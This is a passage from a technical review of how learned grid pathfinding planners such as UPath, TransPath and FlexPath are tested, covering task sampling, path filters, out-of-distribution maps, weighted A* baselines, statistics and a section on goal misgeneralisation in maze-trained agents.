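The simplest rule is to pick the start and goal at random from the open cells. Many of the resulting tasks are short and easy, so testers often favour longer ones. For the TransPath dataset, Kirilenko and colleagues picked a random goal, then drew the start from the third of reachable cells farthest from it by path length. In a straight corridor of 90 cells with the goal at one end, a random start is about 45 steps from the goal on average, and a start from the farthest third is about 75.

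Lehnert and colleagues drew the start and goal cells at random and kept the task only if the shortest path had at least as many steps as the maze was wide. On an empty 30-by-30 map with four-neighbour moves, only about 18% of random pairs are 30 or more steps apart, and those pairs tend to lie towards opposite corners. On winding maps more pairs are far enough apart, so the filter keeps a larger share of the tasks drawn on them.

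### Making sure a path exists

In perfect mazes and random-walk caves, a path connects every pair of open cells. Other maps can contain disconnected regions. For example, a map with 100 open cells might have 90 in one region and 10 in another. These maps need an extra step to ensure that the goal can be reached from the start, and the choice of step changes the tasks.

| Procedure | Tasks in the small region |
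|---|---|
| Keep only the largest region, as Sturtevant does | 0% |
| Draw both cells and discard unsolvable pairs | 1% |
| Draw any goal, then a start that can reach it | 10% |

The second figure is low because both cells must be in the small region, which has 90 ordered pairs compared with 8,010 in the large one. UPF uses the third procedure, so without further filtering it would include many tasks in small pockets.

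It also matters what the tester redraws after rejecting a start and goal. Jian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Patterns*, tested vision-language models, which take images and text, on 16-by-16 maps of safe ground and holes. They drew a map, a start and a goal, and discarded all three if the shortest path had fewer than 25 steps. This was too slow for 32-by-32 maps with a minimum of 50 steps, so for those they listed every start-goal pair that was far enough apart, picked one at random, and discarded the map only if it had no such pair.

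The two methods produce different mixes of maps, although Jian and colleagues describe the second as essentially the same but more efficient. If 30% of pairs are far enough apart on one map and 3% on another, the first method keeps the first map ten times as often, while the second keeps both equally often. Their comparison between map sizes therefore also changes the mix of maps. A tester can correct for this by recording the share of pairs that qualify on each map and weighting scores by that share when averaging.

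### The two UPF filters

Ananikian and colleagues keep a UPF task only if its shortest path is at least 1.05 times as long as the octile distance from start to goal. This removes tasks with nearly straight paths, but it affects open maps much more than mazes.

Under UPF's rules for moving, a single obstacle in the centre of a 7-by-7 map lengthens the path only for the 36 pairs of cells that have it directly between them in a row, column or diagonal. In the 7-by-7 depth-first maze from the discussion of dead ends and loops, 147 pairs have a path no longer than the octile distance, mostly because both cells are in one corridor or close to the same bend. On maps this small any detour adds more than 5%, so every pair with a detour passes.

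| 7-by-7 map | Pairs of open cells | Pairs that pass | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, one central obstacle | 1,128 | 36 | 97% |
| Depth-first maze | 465 | 318 | 32% |

If a tester generated these two maps equally often and started again with a new map after each failure, only about 4% of the tasks would be on the open map. UPF has a fixed 2,000 tasks for each of its ten map types, so the filter cannot change the balance between types, but it can still change the balance within a type, for example by making emptier maps rarer. The tasks that remain on open maps are also unusual because an obstacle blocks the direct route in all of them, so their scores are poor evidence of how well a planner handles ordinary trips across open ground.

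Kirilenko and colleagues use the same threshold of 1.05, but only for their test tasks. Their training set keeps the easy tasks, so their held-out test has a different mix of tasks as well as new maps. In a separate comparison, they used only tasks whose shortest path was more than 1.5 times the octile distance. Removing the network's transformer layers cut the share of shortest paths found on these tasks from 85% to 62%. They chose hard tasks because they expected the layers to help most there, so the effect on ordinary tasks could be smaller.

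UPF's other filter adds up the shortest-path costs to the goal from every cell that can reach it, and requires a total of at least 553. Ananikian and colleagues say they computed this threshold on an open 11-by-11 grid with the goal in the centre. The shortest paths from the other 120 cells contain 220 straight and 220 diagonal moves, so the octile formula gives a total of 220 + 220√2, or about 531, and that grid would fail the filter. The gap is only 4% and affects only goals near the limit, but anyone rebuilding the set should report which value they used.

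The total depends on the region's shape as well as its size. A straight 34-cell corridor with the goal at one end has a total of 561 and passes the filter, although the open grid has more than three times as many cells. The filter is therefore more likely to remove a goal in a compact open pocket than one in a long corridor with the same number of cells.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

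A planner can score lower on a new generator because the paths are longer, even if the layout itself is no harder for it. Shorter paths can likewise raise its score, and at least one transformer has scored higher on an unseen generator than on the one it was trained on.

Suppose that a planner solves 90% of tasks with short paths and 50% of tasks with long paths, whichever generator made the map.

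| Generator | Short-path tasks | Long-path tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| New | 20% | 80% | 58% |

The score falls by 24 points although the planner handles the new layouts as well as the old ones. Sorting the tasks into bins by path length shows this, because within each bin the planner scores the same on both generators. Reweighting the tasks gives a single comparable number. If each short-path task on the new generator counts four times and each long-path task counts a quarter, the new score is also 82%. The weighted average is less precise, with 1,000 weighted tasks giving about the same precision as 310 unweighted ones. Neither method works if the two generators have no path lengths in common.

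Path length is an incomplete measure of difficulty. The Moving AI tasks compared earlier have similar path lengths but very different correction factors. For planners that guide a search, it is often better to bin tasks by the number of cells A* expands, which also reflects dead ends and detours. Lehnert and colleagues do something similar in their held-out test, where the A* traces (written records of the search) have closely matching lengths in the training and test sets.

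Some differences in difficulty have little to do with search. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to fill in randomly hidden parts of a path. They trained and tested separate models on depth-first mazes and on the random-wall maps of Lehnert and colleagues. At 30 by 30, the depth-first mazes have longer paths, but the models scored 94% on them and 86% on the random-wall maps. One possible reason is that a depth-first maze has only one route that never doubles back, while a random-wall map can have several shortest paths and the model has to reproduce the one that A* returned. The two sets also describe walls differently in the text given to the model, which may contribute to the gap.

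Running a classical planner on the same tasks, as in the TransPath comparison with weighted A*, is a quick way to check whether they are harder. It cannot show exactly how much of a learned planner's drop in performance comes from difficulty, because a task that is hard for weighted A* may be easy for a network.

A more direct control is to train a second copy of the network on the new generator and give both copies the same test tasks. The difficulty is then the same for both, while the maps are unfamiliar only to the original. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a control of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Because some of their test mazes are unsolvable, they take the highest score to expect from agents trained entirely on the same kind of maze as the test set, rather than assuming a perfect score is possible. The main drawback is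 having to train another network.

### When the goal is always in the same place

A planner can also learn to rely on the goal's location. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used a video game in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze made with Kruskal's algorithm. The original game places the cheese at random, but they put it in the upper right corner of every training maze. They then trained a network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, with the screen image as input.

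"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a simulated mouse trained to reach cheese in varied mazes, where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was then placed at random, the mouse ignored it and went to that corner. The variety of the training mazes had not helped, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward in all of them.

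Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills on new maps but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a loss of skill, where the agent gets lost or stuck. Both failures lower the success rate, so a tester should also record where each failed run ends. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training environments varied enough to teach general skills. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a result that fits this argument. An agent trained on a small grid with the goal and the lava always in the same places got stuck when either moved, because it had never needed to learn general navigation.

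Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner and enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. Enlarging it improved the agent's results when the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Later work found that the failure is less uniform than the original description suggests. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these networks, trained with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 area. In four example mazes unlike those used in training, the mouse went to the corner in two and to the cheese in the other two. Parts of the network also tracked the cheese's position, so the network had not simply failed to detect it. A test with only a few goal positions could therefore miss the problem or exaggerate it.

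Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much the goal position needs to vary during training. They built similar mazes with the cheese usually in the top left corner, and varied the share of training mazes that had it elsewhere. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, agents continued to favour the corner until that share reached about 10%. In a different game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the goal randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the share needed depends on the task.

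Rare exceptions have little effect on training because ignoring them barely lowers the average reward. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum possible reward on average. Training that ends within 1% of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent that still always goes to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training more often on mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. A maze in which the agent walks past the cheese has high regret, so the agent trains on it more often. In the corner experiment, all the regret-based methods they tried prevented the failure when 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere, and some prevented it with even fewer such mazes.

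They also mapped the failure within a single maze. They made 122 versions with the same walls and start, moved only the cheese, and coloured each square by the agent's average reward when the cheese was there. The same test works for any planner that takes a goal as input, but the tester has to allow for the longer paths to distant squares.

The training tasks need a similar check, because the rules for choosing starts and goals can create accidental patterns. A minimum path length can push starts and goals towards opposite corners, and requiring the start to be a dead end gives every start the same surroundings. Plotting how often each cell serves as a start or a goal, after all filtering, will reveal the corner pattern. Detecting the dead-end pattern requires counting the open neighbours of each start.

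## Measuring a learned heuristic across ten kinds of map

Once the maps and tasks are ready, a tester has to decide what to measure, what to compare it with, and how far to trust the averages. UPath, which Ananikian and colleagues released in February 2026, is a useful example. They trained it only on noise and simple shapes, then tested it on UPF's 20,000 tasks, which come from ten map sources.

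### The UPath experiment

UPath is a network that predicts correction factors for A*. Its first convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods to detect corners and corridor edges. Attention layers then relate distant parts of the map, and further convolutional layers turn the result back into a full grid of factors.

This design comes from TransPath, with two changes. Skip connections carry fine detail from the early layers directly to the late ones. A masked loss leaves obstacle cells and the goal out of the training error, because the correction factor is undefined there.

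Ananikian and colleagues trained three copies of the network on 512,000 tasks each. The Uniform copy trained on half-open noise, the Beta copy on noise whose density varies from map to map, and the Beta-Figures copy on a mixture of that noise and simple shapes. Training each copy took about 2.5 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

None of the copies was trained on streets, floor plans or mazes, all of which UPF contains. But three of the ten UPF sources also start from random noise, which their generators then smooth, filter or mirror. For those sources, the paper's description of the test tasks as completely different from the training tasks is too strong.

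For each task, the test records the cost ratio, the expansions ratio, and whether the path found is a shortest one. The table gives averages over all 20,000 tasks. The last column divides the average excess length by the share of tasks where the path found was not a shortest one, which gives the average excess length among those tasks.

| Planner | Shortest path found | Cost ratio | Expansions ratio | Average excess when not shortest |
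|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPath (Uniform) | 63.2% | 101.1% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| UPath (Beta) | 55.2% | 105.1% | 45.3% | 11.4% |
| UPath (Beta-Figures) | 72.6% | 101.1% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Weighted A*, w = 2 | 32.4% | 103.7% | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| Weighted A*, w = 5 | 14.4% | 107.9% | 47.3% | 9.2% |
| Weighted A*, w = 10 | 13.4% | 109.7% | 45.1% | 11.2% |
| TransPath | 32.3% | 125.9% | 111.4% | 38.3% |

TransPath and weighted A* with w = 2 find a shortest path equally often, but TransPath's other paths are on average 38% longer than the shortest path, compared with 5.5% for weighted A*. Reporting only the share of shortest paths would have made the two planners look equal.

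The paper's abstract reports up to 2.2 times fewer expansions than A*, with paths within 3% of the shortest on average. This result combines two models. At this map size, the Beta copy reduces expansions by a factor of 2.2, but its paths are 5.1% longer than the shortest. The Beta-Figures copy reduces expansions by a factor of 2.1, with paths only 1.1% longer than the shortest.

TransPath's expansions ratio is above 100%, so on average it made more expansions than the search it was meant to speed up. Repeated expansions are one possible cause. With the octile distance, A* never needs to expand a cell twice. A learned heuristic can be inconsistent from one cell to the next, so the search may expand a cell, then find a better route to it and expand it again. A tester should count these repeats, because they take as much time as any other expansion.

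### Weighted A* as a baseline

Plain A* is a weak baseline for a planner that may return longer paths, because weighted A* also reduces expansions by accepting longer paths, and it needs no training. At w = 5 and w = 10, weighted A* expands almost exactly as many nodes as the Beta-Figures and Beta copies. UPath's advantage over it is mainly that its paths are shorter. With about 47% as many expansions as A*, the Beta-Figures copy returns paths 1.1% longer than optimal, while weighted A* returns paths 7.9% longer than optimal.

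The bound on weighted A* poorly predicts how long its paths will be, since even at w = 10 they average less than 10% longer than optimal on UPF. A tester therefore has to run this baseline on the test tasks.

It also helps to compare planners at equal path quality, and for that the UPF table lacks weights below 2. Kirilenko, Andreychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Generative models for grid-based and image-based pathfinding*, the journal version of the TransPath paper, ran a wider range of weights on maps of the kind that TransPath trained on. Their printed table has its two column headings swapped, which is easy to spot because no path can cost less than the shortest one. With the headings corrected, some of the results are:

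| Weight | Cost ratio | Expansions ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100.3% | 82.4% |
| 1.25 | 101.1% | 66.4% |
| 1.5 | 102.1% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 103.5% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 108.3% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 110.2% | 34.3% |

On these maps, a weight of 1.25 gives the same path quality that the Beta-Figures copy has on UPF. The weight needed on UPF is unknown, but it must be below 2, since w = 2 gives a 3.7% excess. If a smaller weight means more expansions, weighted A* would need more than 54.6% of A*'s expansions to match UPath's paths. UPath needs 47.4%, so it would save at least seven percentage points at equal quality.

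Wilt and Ruml (2012) tested that assumption in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*. On grids of 2,000 by 1,200 cells with 35% of cells blocked, raising the weight always reduced the number of expansions. On some other problems, such as a simulated network of cities and roads, a large weight slowed the search, and in one version of that network the search did more work than A*. They found that large weights generally work well when the heuristic correlates strongly with the number of steps left to the goal. The correlation was 0.98 on their grids, but it could be much weaker in a maze, where two cells on either side of a wall may be hundreds of moves apart. A tester should therefore check the weight's effect separately for each generator.

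Ananikian and colleagues also combine the two ratios into one score, (1 − λ) × cost ratio + λ × expansions ratio, where lower is better and λ sets the importance of speed. The Beta-Figures copy beats weighted A* with w = 10 whenever λ is below 0.79. The score is useful only to someone who can choose λ. At λ = 0.5, for example, a 1% longer path is exactly offset by saving 1% of A*'s expansions. That trade-off may suit a video game but be quite wrong for a delivery robot.

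### Expansions and running time

The expansions ratio leaves out the network's prediction time. Kirilenko and colleagues timed both stages on batches of 64 tasks. The network took 9.5 milliseconds per batch on an A100 and 40 milliseconds on a GTX 1660S, a consumer graphics card.

| Planner | Search time | Total with A100 | Total with GTX 1660S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 155 ms | 155 ms | 155 ms |
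| Weighted A*, w = 2 | 77 ms | 77 ms | 77 ms |
| TransPath, correction factor | 60 ms | 69.5 ms | 100 ms |
| TransPath, focal search | 37 ms | 46.5 ms | 77 ms |

On the consumer card, the correction-factor version is slower than weighted A* and the focal-search version only ties with it, although both expand fewer cells.

Batch size also matters, because a graphics processor handles many maps at once almost as quickly as one. On 64-by-64 maps, the Beta and Beta-Figures copies of UPath beat weighted A* with w = 2 when they process five tasks at a time. A robot planning one route at a time would not get that benefit.

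*FlexPath* (Kim, Schönbrod and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner in which a network marks the cells likely to lie on a good path and a focal search then prioritises those cells. The network was more useful on larger maps. On 64-by-64 maps, the planner took 7.05 milliseconds per task, compared with 4.49 for focal search alone. On 256-by-256 maps, it took 32.65 milliseconds, compared with 124.87 for focal search alone.

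Averaging can also hide a slowdown. The published expansions ratios are means of ratios: the tester divides the planner's expansions by those of A* on each task, then averages the results. Small tasks count as much as large ones. Consider a test with two tasks:

| Task | A* expansions | Planner expansions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Large | 2,000 | 2,400 | 120% |
| Total | 2,100 | 2,420 | 115% |

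The planner did 15% more work overall, even though the mean of the two ratios is 70%, which suggests a reduction of almost a third. A tester should report both the ratio of totals, which predicts the total work over many tasks, and the mean of ratios, which describes a typical task. The total running times that Ananikian and colleagues give are sums over the whole test set, so they do not have this problem.

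### TransPath on unfamiliar maps

In its original paper, TransPath had already done badly on unfamiliar city, maze and game maps. For that test, Kirilenko and colleagues took one map of each type from the Moving AI collection, scaled it to 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 cells, and drew 1,000 tasks at each size before filtering.

Each cell in the table gives the result on their held-out test first and the result on this out-of-distribution test second. Besides Neural A* and two versions of TransPath, the table includes a network that predicts the remaining cost directly instead of a correction factor.

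| Planner | Shortest path found | Cost ratio | Expansions ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A*, w = 2 | 41% → 8% | 103.5% → 104.3% | 44% → 58% |
| Neural A* | 30% → 3% | 104.9% → 107.1% | 52% → 63% |
| Direct cost prediction | 79% → 29% | 100.3% → 101.9% | 81% → 149% |
| TransPath, correction factor | 85% → 11% | 100.3% → 106.1% | 37% → 64% |
| TransPath, focal search | 83% → 19% | 100.2% → 105.6% | 26% → 55% |

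The correction-factor version beats weighted A* on all three measures on familiar maps, but on unfamiliar maps it expands more cells and returns longer paths. Direct cost prediction finds the best paths of any planner on the unfamiliar maps, but it also expands by far the most cells.

Mazes account for much of the drop. Kirilenko and colleagues report that results on the city and game maps resemble those on familiar maps, while results on the maze differ sharply, especially in expansions. They give averages only for the three maps together, but these allow a rough estimate for the maze. If focal search needed 26% of A*'s expansions on the city and game maps, as it did on familiar ones, it must have needed about 112% on the maze for the overall average to be 55%. The planner may therefore save no expansions in mazes, even though it saves nearly half on average.

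The network's predictions are more likely to be the main problem than the bound in focal search. The bound can force extra expansions when the shortest path is much longer than the octile distance. Suppose that the octile distance from start to goal is 20 and the shortest path has length 60. Near the goal, cells on that path have f = 60. With w = 2, focal search may expand them only once the lowest f on its list has reached 30, so it must first expand every reachable cell with f below 30, whatever the network predicts. Detours this long are common in mazes. But Kirilenko and colleagues also ran a greedy version without the bound, and it needed 54% of A*'s expansions on the same three maps, almost the same as focal search.

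### Training maps and network design

UPath beats TransPath on UPF by a wide margin. Ananikian and colleagues attribute TransPath's failure to maps unlike those it trained on, but the two planners also have different networks. To help separate these causes, the researchers ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. They retrained the Beta copy without skip connections, and then without skip connections or masking. This last network is the closest to TransPath's.

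| Training maps | Network | Shortest path found | Cost ratio | Expansions ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransPath's | TransPath | 32.3% | 125.9% | 111.4% |
| Beta noise | No skips, no masking | 6.4% | 110.6% | 77.4% |
| Beta noise | Masking only | 51.6% | 105.7% | 53.7% |
| Beta noise | Skips and masking | 55.2% | 105.1% | 45.3% |
| TransPath's | Skips and masking | not tested | not tested | not tested |

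The top two rows differ mainly in their training maps. From the first row to the second, expansions fall by 34 percentage points and paths become shorter on average, but the share of shortest paths drops from 32% to 6%. The changes to the network design then reduce expansions by another 32 points and raise the share of shortest paths to 55%. They therefore account for about half of the total reduction in expansions and all of the gain in shortest paths.

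Even this division is uncertain. The top two rows also differ in training schedule. TransPath trained for 35 passes through the data and UPath for 50, and UPath's peak learning rate was 20 times higher. Masking may also matter more on noise than on TransPath's maps. Half the cells in Beta noise are obstacles on average, so without masking, much of the network's training goes toward predicting values that the search never uses. Training UPath's network on TransPath's maps, the missing run in the last row, would show how much the design helps on its own. This would probably take only a few hours on one graphics processor.

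Comparing UPath's three copies gives cleaner evidence about training maps, because the network and schedule stay the same. Adding shapes to Beta noise raises the share of paths that are shortest from 55% to 73% and cuts the average excess length from 5.1% to 1.1%, but it also raises expansions by two percentage points.

### A familiar source among the ten

TransPath was trained on Tiled Motion Planning (TMP), a dataset in which each map joins four smaller ones containing obstacles such as gaps and traps. TMP is also one of UPF's ten sources. UPF tests UPath on unfamiliar kinds of map, but 2,000 of its 20,000 tasks use the kind TransPath was trained on.

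TransPath therefore did worse on the other sources than its overall average. If it did as well on those 2,000 tasks as in its held-out test, its averages on the other nine sources would be about 120% for expansions and 129% for cost. The true figures could differ somewhat, because the two tests use different methods to choose starts and goals. Before calling any test out-of-distribution, a tester should check the training maps of every planner in it, including the baselines.

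Choosing learned baselines needs similar care. Ananikian and colleagues left out Neural A* and other learned planners because TransPath had already outperformed them. But that ranking comes mainly from familiar maps and can reverse on new ones.

### Reporting each map source separately

Kim and colleagues report every source separately, which makes such a reversal visible. They trained FlexPath and Neural A* on TMP, used the released TransPath network with focal search, and tested all three on TMP and three unfamiliar sources: VoxelGym (maps from a simulated neighbourhood), city maps, and maps from the game StarCraft. Each cell gives the share of shortest paths, then the expansions ratio.

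| Map source | Neural A* | TransPath | FlexPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMP (familiar) | 70% / 32% | 75% / 19% | 89% / 16% |
| VoxelGym | 82% / 31% | 90% / 25% | 96% / 25% |
| City | 50% / 32% | 35% / 43% | 65% / 28% |
| StarCraft | 37% / 43% | 20% / 49% | 53% / 27% |

By both measures, TransPath beats Neural A* on TMP and VoxelGym but loses to it on city and StarCraft maps. It finds a shortest path more often on VoxelGym than on its training maps, probably because the VoxelGym tasks are easier. Across the three unfamiliar sources, it finds a shortest path on an average of 48% of tasks, but its rate on each source is not close to that figure.

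The UPF results are available only as averages over all ten sources, so they don't show how UPath performs in mazes or on streets. Its 47.4% expansions ratio could reflect a similar saving everywhere, or about 41.5% on nine sources and 100%, meaning no saving, on the tenth. The average also gives every source the same weight, which suits a general comparison but not someone planning routes only through buildings. With separate results, that reader could look up the floor plans or apply different weights.

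### Results on larger maps

Ananikian and colleagues repeated the UPF test on 128-by-128 maps with two versions of the Beta-Figures model. One was the network they had trained on 64-by-64 maps, with no further training. The other was a slightly deeper network that they trained at the larger size for about 8.5 hours. They left TransPath out because preliminary trials at this size had gone badly.

| Planner | Shortest path found | Cost ratio | Expansions ratio |
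|---|---|---|---|
| UPath, trained at 64 by 64 | 23.8% | 103.7% | 48.8% |
| UPath, trained at 128 by 128 | 54.2% | 102.4% | 44.0% |
| Weighted A*, w = 2 | 21.2% | 104.5% | 48.2% |
| Weighted A*, w = 5 | 7.2% | 109.2% | 41.4% |
| Weighted A*, w = 10 | 6.4% | 111.0% | 39.3% |

The retrained model meets both parts of the headline claim, needing 2.3 times fewer expansions than A* and finding paths 2.4% longer than optimal. The model trained on smaller maps finds only slightly better paths than weighted A* with w = 2 and needs no fewer expansions. For that model, doubling the side length of the map removed nearly all the benefit of learning, even though the maps came from the same sources.

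The share of shortest paths found drops from 73% to 54% between the two UPath models that were each trained at the size of their test maps. Weighted A* also finds fewer shortest paths at this size, so the drop alone does not show that the second model's guidance is worse.

### How precise the averages are

The UPF table gives a plus-minus figure beside each average, such as 53.8 ± 29.0 for the expansions of the Uniform copy. Ananikian and colleagues call these figures standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, but they must be standard deviations, which measure how much individual tasks differ.

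The figure of 4.9 printed for weighted A* with w = 2 is too large to be a standard error. The algorithm's cost ratio always lies between 100% and 200%, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 50 percentage points. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which is about 141 here, so it cannot exceed 0.36. The TransPath paper has a similar slip, with "standard deviation" in its captions and "standard error" in its text.

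For the Uniform copy, the standard error is 29.0 / 141, or about 0.2 percentage points. A 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 53.4% to 54.2%. A reader who mistakes the printed ± 29.0 for a standard error would think the estimate much less precise than it is. The interval for the Beta-Figures copy's share of shortest paths is similarly narrow, at 72.6% ± 0.6.

TransPath's expansions ratio averages 111.4, with a standard deviation of 134.3. A ratio cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some tasks have very high ratios. TransPath may well reduce expansions on most tasks and greatly increase them on a few. The median and the 95th percentile would show whether it does.

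When two planners differ only slightly, the tester should subtract their ratios task by task and calculate the standard error of those differences. This removes much of the variation in difficulty, because both planners face the same tasks. This method would be the right way to compare the Beta-Figures copy with weighted A* at w = 5, because their expansions differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

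#### Tasks that share a map

The narrow intervals assume that the tasks are independent. UPF's 2,000 tasks from the game Baldur's Gate use only 75 original maps, which Ananikian and colleagues shrink and sometimes rotate by a multiple of 90 degrees. If shrinking a map always gives the same result, these tasks use at most 300 different maps, although the paper describes UPF as 20,000 different maps.

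Tasks on the same map tend to be easy or hard together, so each one adds less information than an independent task would. If m tasks share each map and their results have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as for independent tasks. With 27 tasks per map and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 6.2, so the 2,000 tasks estimate the average about as precisely as 320 independent ones.

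A bootstrap that draws whole maps handles this without an estimate of the correlation:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each map source:
        draw original maps at random, with replacement,
            until there are as many as in the test set
        take every task on each drawn map,
            twice if the map came up twice
    record the average over all these tasks
report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages
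```

Copies also affect the TransPath test set. Kirilenko and colleagues made 64,000 maps by mirroring and rotating parts of 4,000 originals, then drew ten tasks on each map. A tenth of the tasks went into the test set, so before filtering, its 64,000 tasks came from about 400 originals. The bootstrap should therefore resample those originals.

If a test has only one map of each type, no calculation can show how much a planner's performance varies between maps of that type. The three-map test of TransPath, for example, has up to 2,000 maze tasks, but they all use the same maze, so they measure performance very precisely on that maze only. Similarly, the number of map types limits how precisely a test can estimate performance across map types in general. If a planner's average varied between UPF's ten sources with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of that estimate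 would be 15 / √10, or almost 5 points, however many tasks each source had.

#### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. Ananikian and colleagues report one model for each training set. Kim and colleagues state that they trained each method once, with a fixed random seed, and that this is common practice for learned grid planners. Their plus-minus figures measure only the variation between tasks.

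Comparing two FlexPath models gives a hint of how much training can matter. The full model was trained for about 17 hours and the other for 3. The model trained for 3 hours found shortest paths less often on familiar maps (82% against 89%) but more often on StarCraft maps (59% against 53%). The runs differ in their settings as well as in length, so they do not measure random variation, but they do show that a model chosen for its results on familiar maps may be the weaker one on unfamiliar maps.

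Suppose five training runs of one planner give expansions ratios of 44%, 45%, 46%, 47% and 49%. Their average is 46.2% and their standard deviation is 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ± 2.4 points for the average of all possible runs. The interval has to use the five runs as its sample, because testing each network on more tasks would not reduce the differences between networks. With this much variation, the 2.1-point gap between the expansions of UPath's Beta and Beta-Figures copies could be due to chance, but the 17-point gap in their shares of shortest paths would be harder to explain by chance. At 2.5 hours per run, five runs for each of UPath's three training sets would take less than two days on one A100.

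## Training on one generator and testing on the others

A cross-generator table has a row for each training generator and a column for each test generator. The FlexPath test, with one source of training maps and several sources of test maps, fills one row. To fill in the rest, a tester trains a separate copy of the planner on each generator and tests every copy on new maps from all of them. The diagonal cells, where the training and test generators are the same, are held-out tests, and the other cells are out-of-distribution tests.

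Each row shows how one planner's results vary between kinds of map, but some kinds are harder than others for any planner. Comparing results within a column avoids this problem because every planner in it is tested on the same maps. The diagonal cell shows the result for the planner trained on that kind of map, so the gap between it and another cell in the column measures how much worse a planner does when trained on a different kind.

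### Four specialists and one combined planner

Jestel and colleagues made such a table for their laser-guided robot. They trained four specialist planners, one each on sparse, maze, graph and tile-based maps (the last generated by Wave Function Collapse), and a combined planner on all four kinds, drawing one kind at random for each run. Every planner trained for 100 million steps, so the combined planner got no more training overall than a specialist, and less on each kind of map than the specialist for that kind.

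Each planner was trained three times with different random seeds and tested on 1,000 new maps per generator. The table gives the average percentage of runs in which the robot reached the goal.

| Training maps | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
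| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Transfer is much stronger from mazes to sparse maps than in the other direction. The maze specialist succeeds on 84.6% of sparse maps, 14.9 percentage points below the sparse specialist's 99.5%. The sparse specialist succeeds on only 3.3% of mazes, 71.8 points below the maze specialist.

The maze specialist transfers imperfectly to unfamiliar sparse maps, scoring 84.6% against the sparse specialist's 99.5%. Reading only the maze specialist's row can hide this gap, because its score on familiar mazes is even lower.

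A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that sparse maps require less skill. Their obstacles are spaced apart, so a robot can head for the goal and swerve when something is in the way. That approach fails in a maze when the robot meets a long wall. A robot trained in mazes has to learn to keep clear of obstacles on all sides, which is also useful on sparse maps.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models*. They trained copies of a model to draw solutions onto pictures of mazes, each copy on a different maze shape. The copy trained on hexagonal mazes scored 40% on triangular mazes and 30% on square ones, better than the copies trained on those shapes. They suggest that training on hexagonal mazes, which allow more directions of movement, also teaches the model what it needs for the simpler shapes.

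A planner trained on the same source as the test maps is therefore not always the best on them, and the amount of training data can also affect which planner does best. Kim and colleagues trained one FlexPath model on TMP maps and a second on VoxelGym maps. On VoxelGym tasks, the TMP model found a shortest path 95.6% of the time and the VoxelGym model 93.7%. TMP has 512,000 training maps and VoxelGym has 40,000, which may explain why the TMP model did better. With generators, a tester can easily make the training sets equal in size.

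Each specialist's mean in the table includes its result on the generator it was trained on. Without that result, the means are 34.5% for the sparse specialist, 64.0% for maze, 75.0% for graph and 83.7% for tiles. The tile specialist transfers best, but its tile sets include "obstacle" and "labyrinth", so sparse maps and mazes are probably more familiar to it than to the other specialists that weren't trained on them.

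Small differences between single cells may also be due to chance. Across the three training runs, the standard deviation of the mean ranged from 1.1 to 3.5 points, depending on the planner. Jestel and colleagues don't report this figure for single cells, so it is unclear whether the combined planner's 1.6-point lead over the maze specialist on mazes is real.

### How the runs failed

A run can fail through a collision or by running out of time. On mazes, the planners failed in very different ways:

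| Training maps | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Maze | 75.1% | 2.8% | 22.1% |
| Graph | 50.9% | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Tiles | 58.9% | 18.9% | 22.3% |
| All four | 76.7% | 4.2% | 19.1% |

The planner trained on sparse maps drives straight towards the goal and hits a wall. The collision ends the run before the time limit, so this planner never times out.

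The other four planners time out on about a fifth of mazes, whether or not they trained on any, so their success rates differ mainly because their collision rates do. Some runs that ended in a collision might otherwise have timed out. If those runs are excluded, timeouts make up 20% to 28% of the rest, still a much narrower range than for collisions. A lack of maze training therefore mainly increases collisions, while the timeouts suggest a difficulty that maze training does not remove.

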